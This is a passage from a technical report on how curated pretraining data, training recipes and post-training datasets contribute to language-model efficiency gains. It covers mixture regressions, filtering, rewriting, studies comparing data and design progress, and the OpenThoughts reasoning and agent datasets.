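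With a third bucket, such as code, there are two shares to choose, because the third is whatever remains. The curve becomes a surface, which can also show whether mathematics and code help each other. The number of coefficients grows quickly as more buckets are added. The full formula for 200 buckets has about 20,000, while Marin trained just over 1,000 proxy models. With so few runs, a regression has to assume a simpler relationship, for instance that most buckets do not interact, and its recommendation is reliable only if that assumption holds.

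Small models also fail most hard tests outright, so their scores would give the regression nothing to fit. Developers therefore often use bits per byte, which Snorkel AI, a data company, describes as a kind of loss. It measures how well a model predicts a text, such as the correct answer to a test question. If the model gives probability p to a text of n bytes, its bits per byte are −log₂(p)/n. Lower is better, and the number falls smoothly as models improve, even while they are still too weak to answer the question.

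The sampling weights determine how many times the model trains on each document. If the full run lasts 10 trillion tokens, 40% of them are mathematics and the mathematics bucket holds 1 trillion tokens, the model trains on each mathematical document four times. A proxy run of a billion tokens at the same 40% doesn't complete even one pass through the bucket. Unless the developer shrinks the buckets in proportion, the small runs won't show whatever harm repetition does, and the regression will give too much weight to the scarcest material.

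The choice of tests matters as much as the statistics. A regression used to maximise benchmark scores finds the data mixture that suits those benchmarks. This is a mild form of benchmark targeting, even when no test questions remain in the data. A developer who wants a generally capable model therefore needs a broad set of tests.

A mixture also goes out of date when new datasets arrive. Ai2 has published Olmix, a tool that can update an existing mixture without repeating all the small runs. Marin changed its data mix during the large run, and Dial marks an update and a later second phase on the training curve.

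### Strict filtering, repetition and rewriting

A stricter filter raises the average quality of a corpus but shrinks it. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, note that DCLM and FineWeb-Edu removed about 90% of their data. That leaves enough text for a short experiment, but a run of 15 trillion tokens, the length of Llama 3.1's, may have to repeat it many times. If a lab with 20 trillion tokens of clean text keeps the best tenth, a model trained for that long must read everything seven and a half times. If the lab keeps the best half, the model reads everything only one and a half times, but the average quality is lower. The best threshold therefore depends on the length of the run, and a filter that works best in a small experiment may be too strict for a large one.

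Su and colleagues at Nvidia eased the trade-off by combining several classifiers, so that a good page one of them missed could still get through, and by relying less on filtering rules. They also had a language model rephrase documents to provide new wording of the same content for training.

In its technical report for Kimi K2 (2025), Moonshot compared rephrasing with repetition using SimpleQA, a quiz of short factual questions. A model trained ten times on the original text answered 23.8% correctly. Training ten times on one rephrased version raised the score to 27.4%, and training once on each of ten rephrasings raised it to 28.9%. All three versions used ten passes over the same facts, so the five-point gain came from the wording. Most of the gain appeared with the first rewrite, which suggests that clearer text helped at least as much as varied text. Rewriting can introduce errors, so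 Moonshot checks that each new version keeps the original's meaning. It rephrased each corpus at most twice. The comparison covers only recall of facts and doesn't show that rewriting would help equally with reasoning or code.

A language model can also rewrite pages that a strict filter would discard, making them usable for training. *Recycling the Web* (2025) tests this in a setting where good text is so scarce that a model would have to train on the same documents repeatedly. Its method, REWIRE, rewrites pages of moderate quality that pass basic rules but would fail a DCLM-style filter. The rewritten text is more varied than the output of an earlier rephrasing method, and models trained on it score higher on DCLM's tests.

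The rewriting method makes a large difference, according to DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. In the company's tests, 8-billion-parameter models trained on its rewritten corpus, BeyondWeb, scored on average 2.6 points higher than those trained on the synthetic part of Nemotron-CC and 5.1 points higher than those trained on Hugging Face's Cosmopedia, both public synthetic corpora. It also reports training up to 7.7 times faster than on open web data. DatologyAI has an interest in the result, but the gap between synthetic corpora fits the Kimi finding that wording matters.

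### Letting a language model do the curating

The extraction rules and classifiers exist because running a large language model on every web page used to be too expensive. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) replaces both with a language model that receives each page's raw HTML and a plain-language description of useful training data, then either turns the page into training text or discards it.

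From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, this yielded 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's method and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. Removing DCLM's quality filter could raise its yield only about tenfold, so some of the extra text must be material that DCLM's earlier steps had lost. Liang also trained models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters on the text, and they reached up to 12.9% fewer bits per byte than models trained on either rival corpus. For a model that started at 1 bit per byte, a 12.9% reduction would raise the typical probability it gives to each correct byte from 50% to about 55%.

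To make the method practical for the whole web, Liang trained a chain of three much smaller models, the largest with 68 million parameters, to imitate the large one. The chain matches the original on 94.6% of decisions about what to keep, and the best models trained on its output improved on the earlier results by another 5.3% to 9.1%. The chain may have beaten the original because smaller models can process many more pages. It produced Atlantic-CC, a corpus of 17.1 trillion tokens, nearly as many as Marin's full run used. The code and models are public.

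The largest model in these experiments has 2.9 billion parameters, and nobody has yet shown that the gain holds for models the size of Kimi or DeepSeek. But the approach makes curation much simpler to set up, because a small team can rewrite a page of instructions more easily than it can rebuild a set of extractors, rules and classifiers.

### Improving one language to help another

Models that train on many languages often get worse at each one, and researchers have usually blamed a lack of parameters. *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026), also from DatologyAI, argues that poor data causes much of the problem. To test this, the company trained models with 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens each, half of them English and half in one of 13 other languages. It changed only the data, comparing three versions: neither half curated, only the English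 half curated, and both halves curated.

Curating only the English half of the data improved scores in the other language in 12 of 13 cases (all but Bengali), by 3.9% on average. Better non-English data also raised English scores, by 1.2% on average. Curating both halves, with methods built for each language, raised the non-English scores by 16.9%. These are relative gains, so a score of 40 would rise to about 41.6 with better English data and to 46.8 with both. Better data in one language evidently helps with another, but most of the improvement still requires curating data in the language itself.

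Translation gave a similar result. Adding machine translations of randomly chosen English pages barely helped, but translations of high-quality English pages raised scores by 5.1% over the same baseline. A lab can therefore supplement a language that has little good text by translating well-curated English into it.

The uncurated versions came from DCLM and FineWeb2, whose makers had already filtered them heavily, so the company improved on public data that was already well curated. One of its models, which has 3 billion parameters and was trained with 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, beat Liquid AI's LFM-2.5-1.2B, which used about ten times as much compute. The company's claims about compute need care, because part of that tenfold difference comes from the choice of model size. Liquid AI trained a very small model on 28 trillion tokens, presumably to make it cheap to run, and a model that small gains little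 from its last trillions of tokens. The curated data later went into a much larger open-weight model, Trinity Large.

### What curation costs, and who can do it

Nearly everything described so far is public. Marin has released its list of sources, its processing code and the results of its proxy runs. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC Data Curation* documents a pipeline for extraction, deduplication, scoring and rewriting that can run on anything from a single machine to a large cluster.

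Curation takes little compute compared with a full training run. If each of Marin's 1,000 proxy models had taken 10¹⁹ FLOP, together they would have used 0.4% of the compute of the 535-billion-parameter run. That is a generous allowance per model, since *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) used no larger budget to measure the contribution of better corpora. Running a model over the whole corpus takes more compute. *24 Trillion Tokens, 0 Crashes* (Chia, 2025) describes how the start-up Essential AI did this for a 24-trillion-token dataset in a week, using 90,000 GPU hours, which would cost $180,000 at $2 an hour.

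These figures cover running each method once, after it was known to work. Finding the methods takes many failed attempts, and a smaller lab avoids much of that expense by starting from published pipelines.

Curation can accelerate training, so that a model reaches the same ability sooner, or it can advance the model to an ability it would never reach with more of the same data. Whether a lab short of compute gains more from curation than a rich one depends on which of these effects curation has. *Advancement or Acceleration?*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, separates the two using a very simple learner that imitates a teacher through examples and is then tested against a different teacher, at an angle φ from the first. With unlimited data, the learner copies its own teacher perfectly and still gets a share φ/π of the test wrong. At an angle of 18 degrees, this leaves an error of 10%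 that no amount of the same data removes, but selecting examples that point towards the test can reduce it. If the two teachers agree, more data eventually removes the error anyway, and curation only saves time.

Real language models are far more complicated, but the distinction is useful. Acceleration helps a lab most when it can't afford to train for longer, since a richer rival could reach the same point by spending more. But the rival can read the same papers and accelerate too. The largest companies also seem to have switched to their own web crawlers, as Hall notes, while open projects such as Marin and Nemotron still depend on Common Crawl.

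Marin's results show that a published pipeline does not by itself put a lab near the frontier. Its smaller model, Snowball, has 67 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active, and trained on 10 trillion tokens. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. The pretraining corpus may not be the main reason for this gap. Feuer says that there is very little good public data for reinforcement learning, and that other new labs buy theirs from brokers.

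## Do efficiency gains come more from data or from model design?

Alibaba built and trained Qwen3 in nearly the same way as Meta did Llama 2 about two years earlier, but Qwen3 performs far better. Beren Millidge bases much of his August 2025 essay on this comparison and attributes the difference almost entirely to data. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on random web pages, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He thinks a developer would need orders of magnitude more compute to match Qwen3 by using more of Llama 2's kind of data.

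Millidge also expects that a model of GPT-4's size trained on data like GPT-3's would do substantially worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark. No lab has released such a model, so outsiders tend to credit scale with gains that came from data.

He defines good data as data close to the tasks people care about or, he adds cynically, close to the tests. He compares Qwen3 to a child drilled for one exam since birth and Llama 2 to a child with no preparation, but he expects Llama 2 to know more about obscure forum posts from 2008. On this view, much of the benefit of better data comes from targeting benchmarks, though users often want the skills the benchmarks test.

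The comparison doesn't isolate data quality, because Qwen3's corpus was also larger and training on more tokens takes more compute. Millidge admits that he is relying on experience and has no detailed evidence, but he proposes a test. Models would be trained with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on both a 2022 corpus and a 2025 corpus, using the same amount of compute. He expects more of the improvement to come from the corpus than from the recipe.

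### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new data

Patel and Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. Qwen3's training data isn't public, so they used one public model recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. Each recipe covers the architecture, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights), the starting values and the learning-rate schedule. The recipes run from GPT-2 to Ai2's OLMo-2, and the corpora from OpenWebText (about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had upvoted) to Ultra-FineWeb.

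The experiment covered five training budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, with several model sizes tested at each budget to find the best balance between parameters and tokens. Every model used GPT-2's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the experiment doesn't measure gains from better tokenizers.

Patel and Han compared the corpora using OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. Comparing them by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, would have been unfair because a model does best on text that resembles its training data. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in corpora had a multiplier of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for six years of improvements in recipes.

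The 12.0 reflects the quality of the text much more than its quantity. By the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with roughly 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has more tokens than that. Modern corpora also let a developer train on trillions of tokens with little repetition, but runs this short are too small to benefit.

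### Why the two gains don't multiply

Over six years, a multiplier of 12.0x works out to 1.51x a year, and one of 3.7x to 1.24x a year. If the gains were independent, upgrading both the corpus and the recipe would give a total gain of 44x, or 1.88x a year. But Patel and Han measured the joint gain directly and found 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years.

Noise doesn't easily explain the gap. Multiplying the low ends of Patel and Han's error ranges for the two separate gains still gives 26, which is above the joint range's high end of 20. But those ranges cover one standard deviation, and they think the true uncertainty about the recipes is larger because they could do only limited tuning on each one.

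How much of the gain is credited to each ingredient therefore depends on which one is improved first. Suppose Patel and Han measured each gain with the other ingredient held at its 2019 version. Holding it at its 2025 version gives the same two splits in the opposite order. The last column divides the joint gain on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural scale for multipliers.

| Order of upgrades | Gain from data | Gain from recipe | Data's share of the joint gain |
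|---|---|---|---|
| Data first, then recipe | 12.0 | 1.25 | 92% |
| Recipe first, then data | 4.1 | 3.7 | 52% |

Data contributes more to efficiency gains than model design in both orders, but only slightly more in one of them. The headline ratio of 3.24 between the two multipliers makes the result look more decisive than it is.

Patel and Han nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent. They base this on a grid of all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, where adding a fixed number of points for each corpus and each recipe explains 88% of the variation in OLMES scores. But a formula can fit scores that well and still miss a large interaction. For example, if the old recipe scored 30 on old data and 37 on new data, while the new recipe scored 34 and 38, this kind of formula would explain 94% of the variation, even though the new recipe would be worth four points on old data and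 only one on new data. The corpus would account for most of the variation, so the change in the recipe's smaller effect would barely reduce the fit.

Gains in score also differ from compute multipliers. Effects that add up in points multiply in compute only if each tenfold increase in compute raises the score of every combination of corpus and recipe by the same amount. The multipliers matter more to a lab deciding where to focus its effort. Judging by them, a good corpus and a good recipe partly substitute for or depend on each other.

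### Gains that grow with compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period and emphasizes model design. It tries to explain an earlier estimate that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. That estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho of Epoch AI and co-authors fitted a statistical model to published results from hundreds of systems. This method gives a total but can't easily separate the effects of individual inventions.

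Gundlach and colleagues instead ran experiments, first replacing components of a tiny modern Transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, with older ones. The multiplier was 1.87 for moving the normalisation step, which keeps numbers inside the network in a stable range, 1.09 for simplifying that step, 1.44 for a newer way of encoding word positions, 1.17 for a newer activation function, and less than 1.05 for newer learning-rate schedules. Multiplying such separate estimates predicts a gain of 3.55 for four changes, but reverting all four at once reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33. The researchers liken this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it may run worse than it did in the Model T.

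They then trained Transformers and the older LSTM networks at a range of sizes, all on the same web corpus, and fitted each family's results with

loss = 1.9 + A / C^α

where C is training compute, A is a constant and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for modern Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Setting the two losses equal shows how much more compute an LSTM needs:

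LSTM compute / Transformer compute ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Here C is the Transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The advantage was 7.9 in the smallest runs, and five tenfold increases would multiply any starting advantage by almost 90. The gain from switching to Transformers therefore grows with scale, whereas later refinements to the Transformer hardly changed the exponent.

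The second scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divided compute between parameters and tokens. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended that a developer with ten times as much compute should use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many tokens. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that parameters and tokens should grow by about the same factor. Gundlach and colleagues class this as an algorithmic improvement, but it meant that developers should train on more data.

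The paper's original version estimated that efficiency improved by a factor of 6,930 from 2012 to 2023. A revision in November 2026 cut this to 3,360, or a factor of 2.1 a year. The switch to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction for 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the revised gain on a logarithmic scale.

The total gain is very sensitive to the fitted exponents. Raising or lowering the difference between them by a quarter, while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The same two changes remain the largest contributors throughout that range, so the ranking is much more certain than the size of the gain.

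These results conflict with Patel and Han's less than they seem to. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so an experiment that starts with it leaves out the largest gain Gundlach and colleagues found. For the years both studies cover, they agree fairly well about design. In a later essay, Gundlach calculates that the original experiments imply a 2.85-fold gain for small models between 2019 and 2023, or about 1.3-fold a year, close to the 1.24-fold a year that Patel and Han found for recipes.

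Scale dependence also makes it hard to say how fast design is improving, because the answer depends on the baseline. If a lab trains the same kind of Transformer every year with more compute, the model's advantage over an LSTM keeps growing, even though there has been no algorithmic progress since the previous year's Transformer.

Neither of the two big changes can explain how a non-frontier lab now comes close to the frontier, because every lab has had both for years. If anything, they widen the gap, because, as Gundlach and colleagues observe, gains that grow with compute have helped large developers more than small ones.

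### What loss misses

Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a fixed web corpus, C4, and did not experiment with different corpora. A better mixture of training data may do little to improve loss on C4. For example, if a developer replaces some ordinary web pages with mathematics problems and worked solutions, the model may become much better at mathematics but slightly worse at predicting web pages.

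*LLMs on the Line* (2025) examines how loss on training text relates to loss on other tasks. Changing the pretraining data altered that relationship most, while model size, context length and optimizer settings had little or no effect. Two models with the same loss on their training text can therefore perform very differently on tasks if they learned from different data. A study that measures only loss on training text will capture most of the benefit of a better optimizer but can miss much of the benefit of better data.

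The revised total of 22,000 is an estimate based on loss, so it probably also leaves out much of data's effect on tests and can't put a limit on data's contribution. Dividing it by 3,360 leaves an unexplained factor of about 6.5, which could include data, tokenizers and many small inventions. One of the paper's co-authors has said on LessWrong, a discussion forum, that the study doesn't claim that data makes up this remainder or explains improvements in capability more broadly.

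The person who reposted Millidge's essay on LessWrong first cited the study as support for it, then corrected this after other readers pointed out the mistake. That person later wrote that the title, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, overclaims, and that data explains a "non-trivial amount of progress" but compute is the main driver. This is one reader's revised opinion and is not based on a new measurement of data. Millidge's own argument was about benchmarks, which the study did not test.

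Test scores are hard to extrapolate. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing results and found that task performance followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. Patel and Han's largest runs used about 1/400,000 of the compute Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-R1, so applying their figure of 12.0 to a model of that size is as bold an extrapolation as the one from small LSTMs to frontier models.

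### Attempts to add everything up

Epoch AI's Anson Ho has reviewed both explanations and doubts that either accounts for all the progress. His best guess is that improvements in algorithms and data together reduce the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier, but the changes in architecture between them look far too modest to explain a gain that large.

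Ho considers Millidge's case for data the best available. He thinks its strongest part is the argument about synthetic data and distillation, because both can cut training compute dramatically. But some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress. Scale dependence could explain part of the remaining progress, although Ho is wary of relying on one paper that extrapolates over five orders of magnitude. He also notes that models improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that more easily than an improvement that only helps when compute increases.

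His earlier estimates assumed that every lab had equally good software at any given time. That is clearly false, as he acknowledges, and he credits the economist Parker Whitfill with showing that it could bias the results badly. The assumption is a particular problem when judging non-frontier labs, because the question is whether their software is better or worse than their rivals'.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has never trained a language model, breaks down the gains differently in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He estimates that changes to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer, add up to perhaps a factor of 10. He puts data, long context windows, hardware-specific optimisation and new kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, in separate categories.

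As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, learning algorithms 5, optimisation 2.5 and better data 8, which multiply to 600. This breakdown is plausible, but he chose the last three factors to fit the total. Halving the factor for data and doubling the one for algorithms would fit just as well.

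Readers replied that he had underrated algorithms. One listed more than a dozen techniques used by DeepSeek and Moonshot that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including the Muon optimizer, which the reader credited with a twofold efficiency gain. Gundlach answered that most of these fell outside the study's period, which ended in mid-2023. The same reader also cited results on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, reached the same score with about a tenth of the compute that two openly published model families needed in 2023.

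The reader offered this as a large gain without distillation or synthetic data, but Byrnes noticed that the training data differed too. Gopher's corpus contained about 20 times as much text from books. Its lead could have come from the books or from better tuning, and finding out which would require retraining one of the models on the other's data. Either way, the older model's win is at least as consistent with an advantage in private data as with steady progress in algorithms.

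### A competition with the data held fixed

The strongest evidence that design has contributed more than Patel and Han's figure of 3.7 comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition that began in 2024. Programmers race to train a 124-million-parameter model, about the size of GPT-2 Small, to a fixed loss on a fixed corpus. They can change the architecture, optimizer and code, but not the data. Gundlach calculates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) that the speedrun records and earlier replications of GPT-2 together amount to an efficiency gain of about 30 times since 2019, or 1.6 times a year. Nearly all of the speedrun's gains came from using fewer operations rather than running them faster.

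At 1.6 a year, six years of design would give a factor of about 17, well above the 3.7 for design and also above the 12.0 for data. But the contestants could tune everything to one small model and one loss target, a much narrower goal than that of the developers whose recipes Patel and Han used. OLMo-2's designers, for example, needed a recipe that would stay stable through a long, expensive run. The competition's founder, Keller Jordan, also says that some of the tricks are unlikely to work at larger sizes. The speedrun therefore probably overstates what design offers a large lab, but it also shows that design gains can exceed 3.7, even for small models.

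Gundlach also uses the GPT-2 replications to estimate data's contribution. Karpathy matched GPT-2 XL's HellaSwag score with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, whereas he believes OpenAI trained the original on about 100 billion tokens, many of them repeats. Some of that reduction comes from avoiding repetition and choosing a better ratio of tokens to parameters. Gundlach estimates that data quality alone accounts for a gain of a factor of 2 to 4, and that better data and better use of it together account for a factor of around 10. This made him more sceptical that most progress comes from data, except on specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

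Patel and Han's later experiment weakens Gundlach's case for putting so much weight on how developers use their data. They chose the best model size for each corpus, and their runs were probably too short to repeat much of even the smallest corpus, yet better data still had a multiplier of 12.0. Their result depends on one set of tests, but Gundlach's depends on mostly anecdotal information about how OpenAI trained GPT-2, and he warns that some of his figures could be off by a factor of three or four.

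### Do small models exaggerate the value of clean data?

Patel and Han raise one of the main objections to their own result, which is that a multiplier measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP may shrink as models grow. A small model has little capacity, so every junk page it learns from displaces something useful. A large model may have room to learn from both the junk and the good pages.

Researchers had already seen a version of this with images. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) reports that keeping only the best 10–20% of captioned images worked best in short training runs, but that keeping more of them worked better in runs 20 times as long, where the small set was repeated many times.

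Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested the most extreme alternative for text, not filtering at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept about half the sample, while the strictest, DCLM's full pipeline, kept 2.1%, or about 14 million tokens. They then trained models with between 15 million and 1 billion parameters on each version, long enough to see which version would eventually give the lowest loss.

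With a 15-million-parameter model, most of the five filtered versions stayed ahead of the raw sample however long training lasted. From about 330 million parameters upwards, the raw sample eventually beat all five, and it did so sooner with larger models. The researchers measured loss on three other corpora, including educational pages and synthetic textbooks, so the raw sample didn't win just because the test text resembled it.

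Mohri and colleagues also added documents whose words they had shuffled into random order. These documents hurt the smallest model, but the larger 330-million-parameter model ended up doing better with most of these mixtures than without them. Shuffling "The capital of France is Paris" still leaves "France" and "Paris" in the same document, and a large enough model can use that connection.

The objection is therefore right about the direction, but the crossover would take a very large amount of compute. From runs on samples of up to 10 billion tokens, the researchers predict that DCLM's full pool of 240 trillion unfiltered tokens could start to beat a filtered version at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 250,000 times the estimated compute of DeepSeek-R1. The best filter should become looser long before filtering stops helping, so part of the 12.0 probably disappears at realistic scales. The experiment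 tested only the removal of text, so it doesn't show whether large models benefit from rewritten pages or new sources, which add text.

Some evidence from larger runs suggests that the gain shrinks but doesn't disappear. The DCLM paper compared corpora at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, ten to a thousand times Patel and Han's largest compute budget. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the paper claimed a tenfold gain for its own corpus, though most common web corpora were within a factor of 3 of each other.

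Design gains, by contrast, may grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture of experts gives a constant 2× gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found larger gains, 7× at 10²² FLOP in one and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. In both studies, the gain grows with compute. OLMo-2 doesn't use mixture of experts, so Patel and Han's 3.7× estimate for design excludes this gain. Since data's multiplier is likely to fall with scale and design's is likely to rise, the two could be much closer at the scale of Kimi or DeepSeek than 12.0 to 3.7.

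### Easy questions in English

OLMES consists mostly of multiple-choice questions in English prose, which affects which corpora score well. The clearest example is the Pile, a public corpus that did worse than the older OpenWebText in Patel and Han's runs. The Pile has 22 sources, including code, patents, legal opinions and scientific papers. Patel and Han think it did worse because patents and code do little to help a model answer everyday questions. The ranking might well reverse on a programming test.

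It is less clear that the choice of tests exaggerates data's importance overall. Ultra-FineWeb is ordinary web text filtered for quality, and it was not designed to teach competition mathematics or software engineering. Labs now buy or generate data specifically for those skills. Patel and Han did not test such data, or any synthetic data, expert-written data or new private sources. On harder tests, the multiplier for specialised data could be far larger than 12, partly because the data may be aimed at the benchmarks themselves.

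A corpus with a multiplier of 12 on OLMES may have a multiplier below 1 on legal texts or code. Design improvements usually carry over better to other kinds of text, since an optimizer that speeds up training on English prose will probably also speed up training on code.

### Design that makes large runs possible

Some inventions keep larger training runs from failing, and a compute multiplier can't describe that benefit. Patel and Han think such inventions were the main contribution of model research. As models grow, training can become unstable, the hardware can run out of memory, and chips can spend most of their time waiting for data. Work on normalisation, attention and parallel computing removed such obstacles. Patel and Han compare old models to small sailboats, which need carefully chosen cargo, and new ones to container ships, which may be no faster but can carry almost anything.

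Training was unstable even in the small experiment, where a model trained on the Pile with a version of the GPT-3 recipe had loss spikes. A recipe that fails halfway through a run costing millions of dollars is useless, however efficient it was until then.

Much of this work keeps efficiency from falling. A reader who replied to Byrnes listed how much of their chips' theoretical speed large training runs had achieved. It was 30% in a 2019 run on a single chip, and between 38% and 55% in several later runs on thousands of chips. Engineers had to solve harder communication problems just to stay in that range. An outsider would see more compute and no algorithmic progress, although the extra compute would have been little use without the engineering.

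This contribution is real but hard to compare with a multiplier for data. It also explains less of the difference between labs once the methods are public, because a lab that adopts a stable published design gets most of the benefit without repeating the failures that led to it.

### Pretraining is only part of the story

Neither experiment includes post-training, though Patel and Han acknowledge that reinforcement learning produced many of the gains of the past two years. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on tests such as GPQA and MATH by as much as they would have with about ten times more pretraining compute. He lists this gain as comparable to that from six years of better corpora in Patel and Han's experiment, and it arrived within a few months.

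Assigning that gain to data or design is even harder than it is for pretraining. One reader of Byrnes's essay argued that a set of automatically checkable problems was of little use for training until somebody invented a way to learn from them, so credit can't be split between the two. The reader would also count synthetic data as an algorithmic gain, since a better algorithm produces it. By that rule, all of AlphaGo Zero's skill at Go came from its algorithm, because it learned by playing against itself. Millidge's rule, however, counts the tasks and example answers as data, regardless of who or what made them.

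No one has measured how the benefit of reinforcement learning changes with the scale of pretraining. Forethought expects this benefit to grow, because a weak model succeeds too rarely to learn much. If so, better pretraining data could both improve the model directly and give reinforcement learning more successes to reward. An experiment that stops at the end of pretraining would not measure the second benefit.

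## What do curated examples and tasks add after pretraining?

Fine-tuning on 1.2 million worked solutions raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 24.0% to 55.3% on twelve tests of mathematics, programming and science. The solutions came from OpenThoughts, an academic project that publishes its data and code. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 1,000 controlled experiments run to decide how to build the set.

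### How to build a set of worked solutions

The developer first collects questions from sources such as programming contests, physics forums and textbooks, or has a language model write new ones, then filters out the less useful questions. A teacher model answers each remaining question and writes out its reasoning, often several times to provide different solutions for training the student model. The developer may discard solutions that fail a check, for instance because the final number is wrong. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the student on the remaining solutions.

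The student model scores much higher when its training solutions include long written reasoning. Guha and colleagues took 12,000 solutions and removed the passages where the teacher model expresses doubt and tries again. This cut the average solution from about 11,600 tokens to 300, and the student's average score fell from 51.4% to 26.3%. Keeping only solutions that were already short also lowered the score, although that left fewer examples to train on.

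### Which choices mattered

The researchers changed one stage at a time. For each option, they built 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and measured the model's average score on eight tests. They usually carried the best option into the next stage.

| Stage | Options compared | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Question source | 27 sources for code, 21 for mathematics, 14 for science | 17 points between the best and worst code sources |
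| Mixing sources | Best 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 | Best two code sources beat sixteen by 5 points |
| Filtering questions | A language model's signals of difficulty, older classifiers, random choice | About 4 points over random for mathematics, 6 for code |
| Answers per question | 1, 4 or 16 | Little difference for a set of fixed size |
| Checking answers | Several filters, or none | No clear gain |
| Teacher | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | QwQ-32B beat R1 by about 2 to 3 points |

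The choice of questions mattered most. Sampling 16 answers per question didn't improve a training set of fixed size, but it let the researchers make a much larger set from the same questions. Student models learned more from QwQ-32B's solutions than from DeepSeek-R1's, even though DeepSeek-R1 is the stronger model and scores 23 points higher on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions.

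The finding that checking answers doesn't help may apply only to small student models. With an earlier OpenThoughts dataset, checking lowered a 7B model's average from 45.0% to 41.9% but raised a 32B model's from 62.1% to 64.5%. The stages were also chosen one after another, which leaves interactions between them untested. For instance, checking might help more with worse questions or a less reliable teacher.

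The final model, OpenThinker3-7B, beat every comparable model trained on public data. The small Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs averaged 42.9%, and two teams that trained it further with reinforcement learning reached 52.9% and 51.6%. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 8B, trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on 3.9 million examples, reached 53.2%. OpenThinker3-7B beat the last three by only a small margin, but it used fine-tuning alone.

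Its gains also extended to some tests that the researchers had kept out of their experiments. On a 2025 contest from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, the score rose from 2.0% to 42.7%, but on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers specialist knowledge, it fell from 12.7% to 10.2%. Worked solutions are probably much better at teaching a model to use what it already knows than at teaching it new facts.

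### Recording an agent at work

An agent acts on a computer over many steps, so it is trained on trajectories, which record a task, each command the teacher model gave and what the computer returned. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to trajectories in more than 100 experiments. The teacher, usually Zhipu's GLM-4.7, worked in an isolated virtual computer through a harness, the software that passes a model's commands to the machine and returns the results. Each experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 trajectories.

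Task choice again had the largest effect. Depending on which of 95 sources the training tasks came from, models scored between 0% and 32.3% on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real bugs in published software. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had the best benchmark results of five candidate teachers but produced the weakest students. Removing trajectories with fewer than five turns helped, even with the total number of training tokens held equal.

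Whether rewriting tasks helped depended on the size of the set. At 10,000 examples, making tasks harder or more varied brought no reliable gain. In larger sets, having the teacher repeat the same tasks stopped helping between 31,600 and 100,000 examples. When the researchers then turned 997 questions about the Tezos blockchain into more than 21,000 differently worded tasks, scores kept rising.

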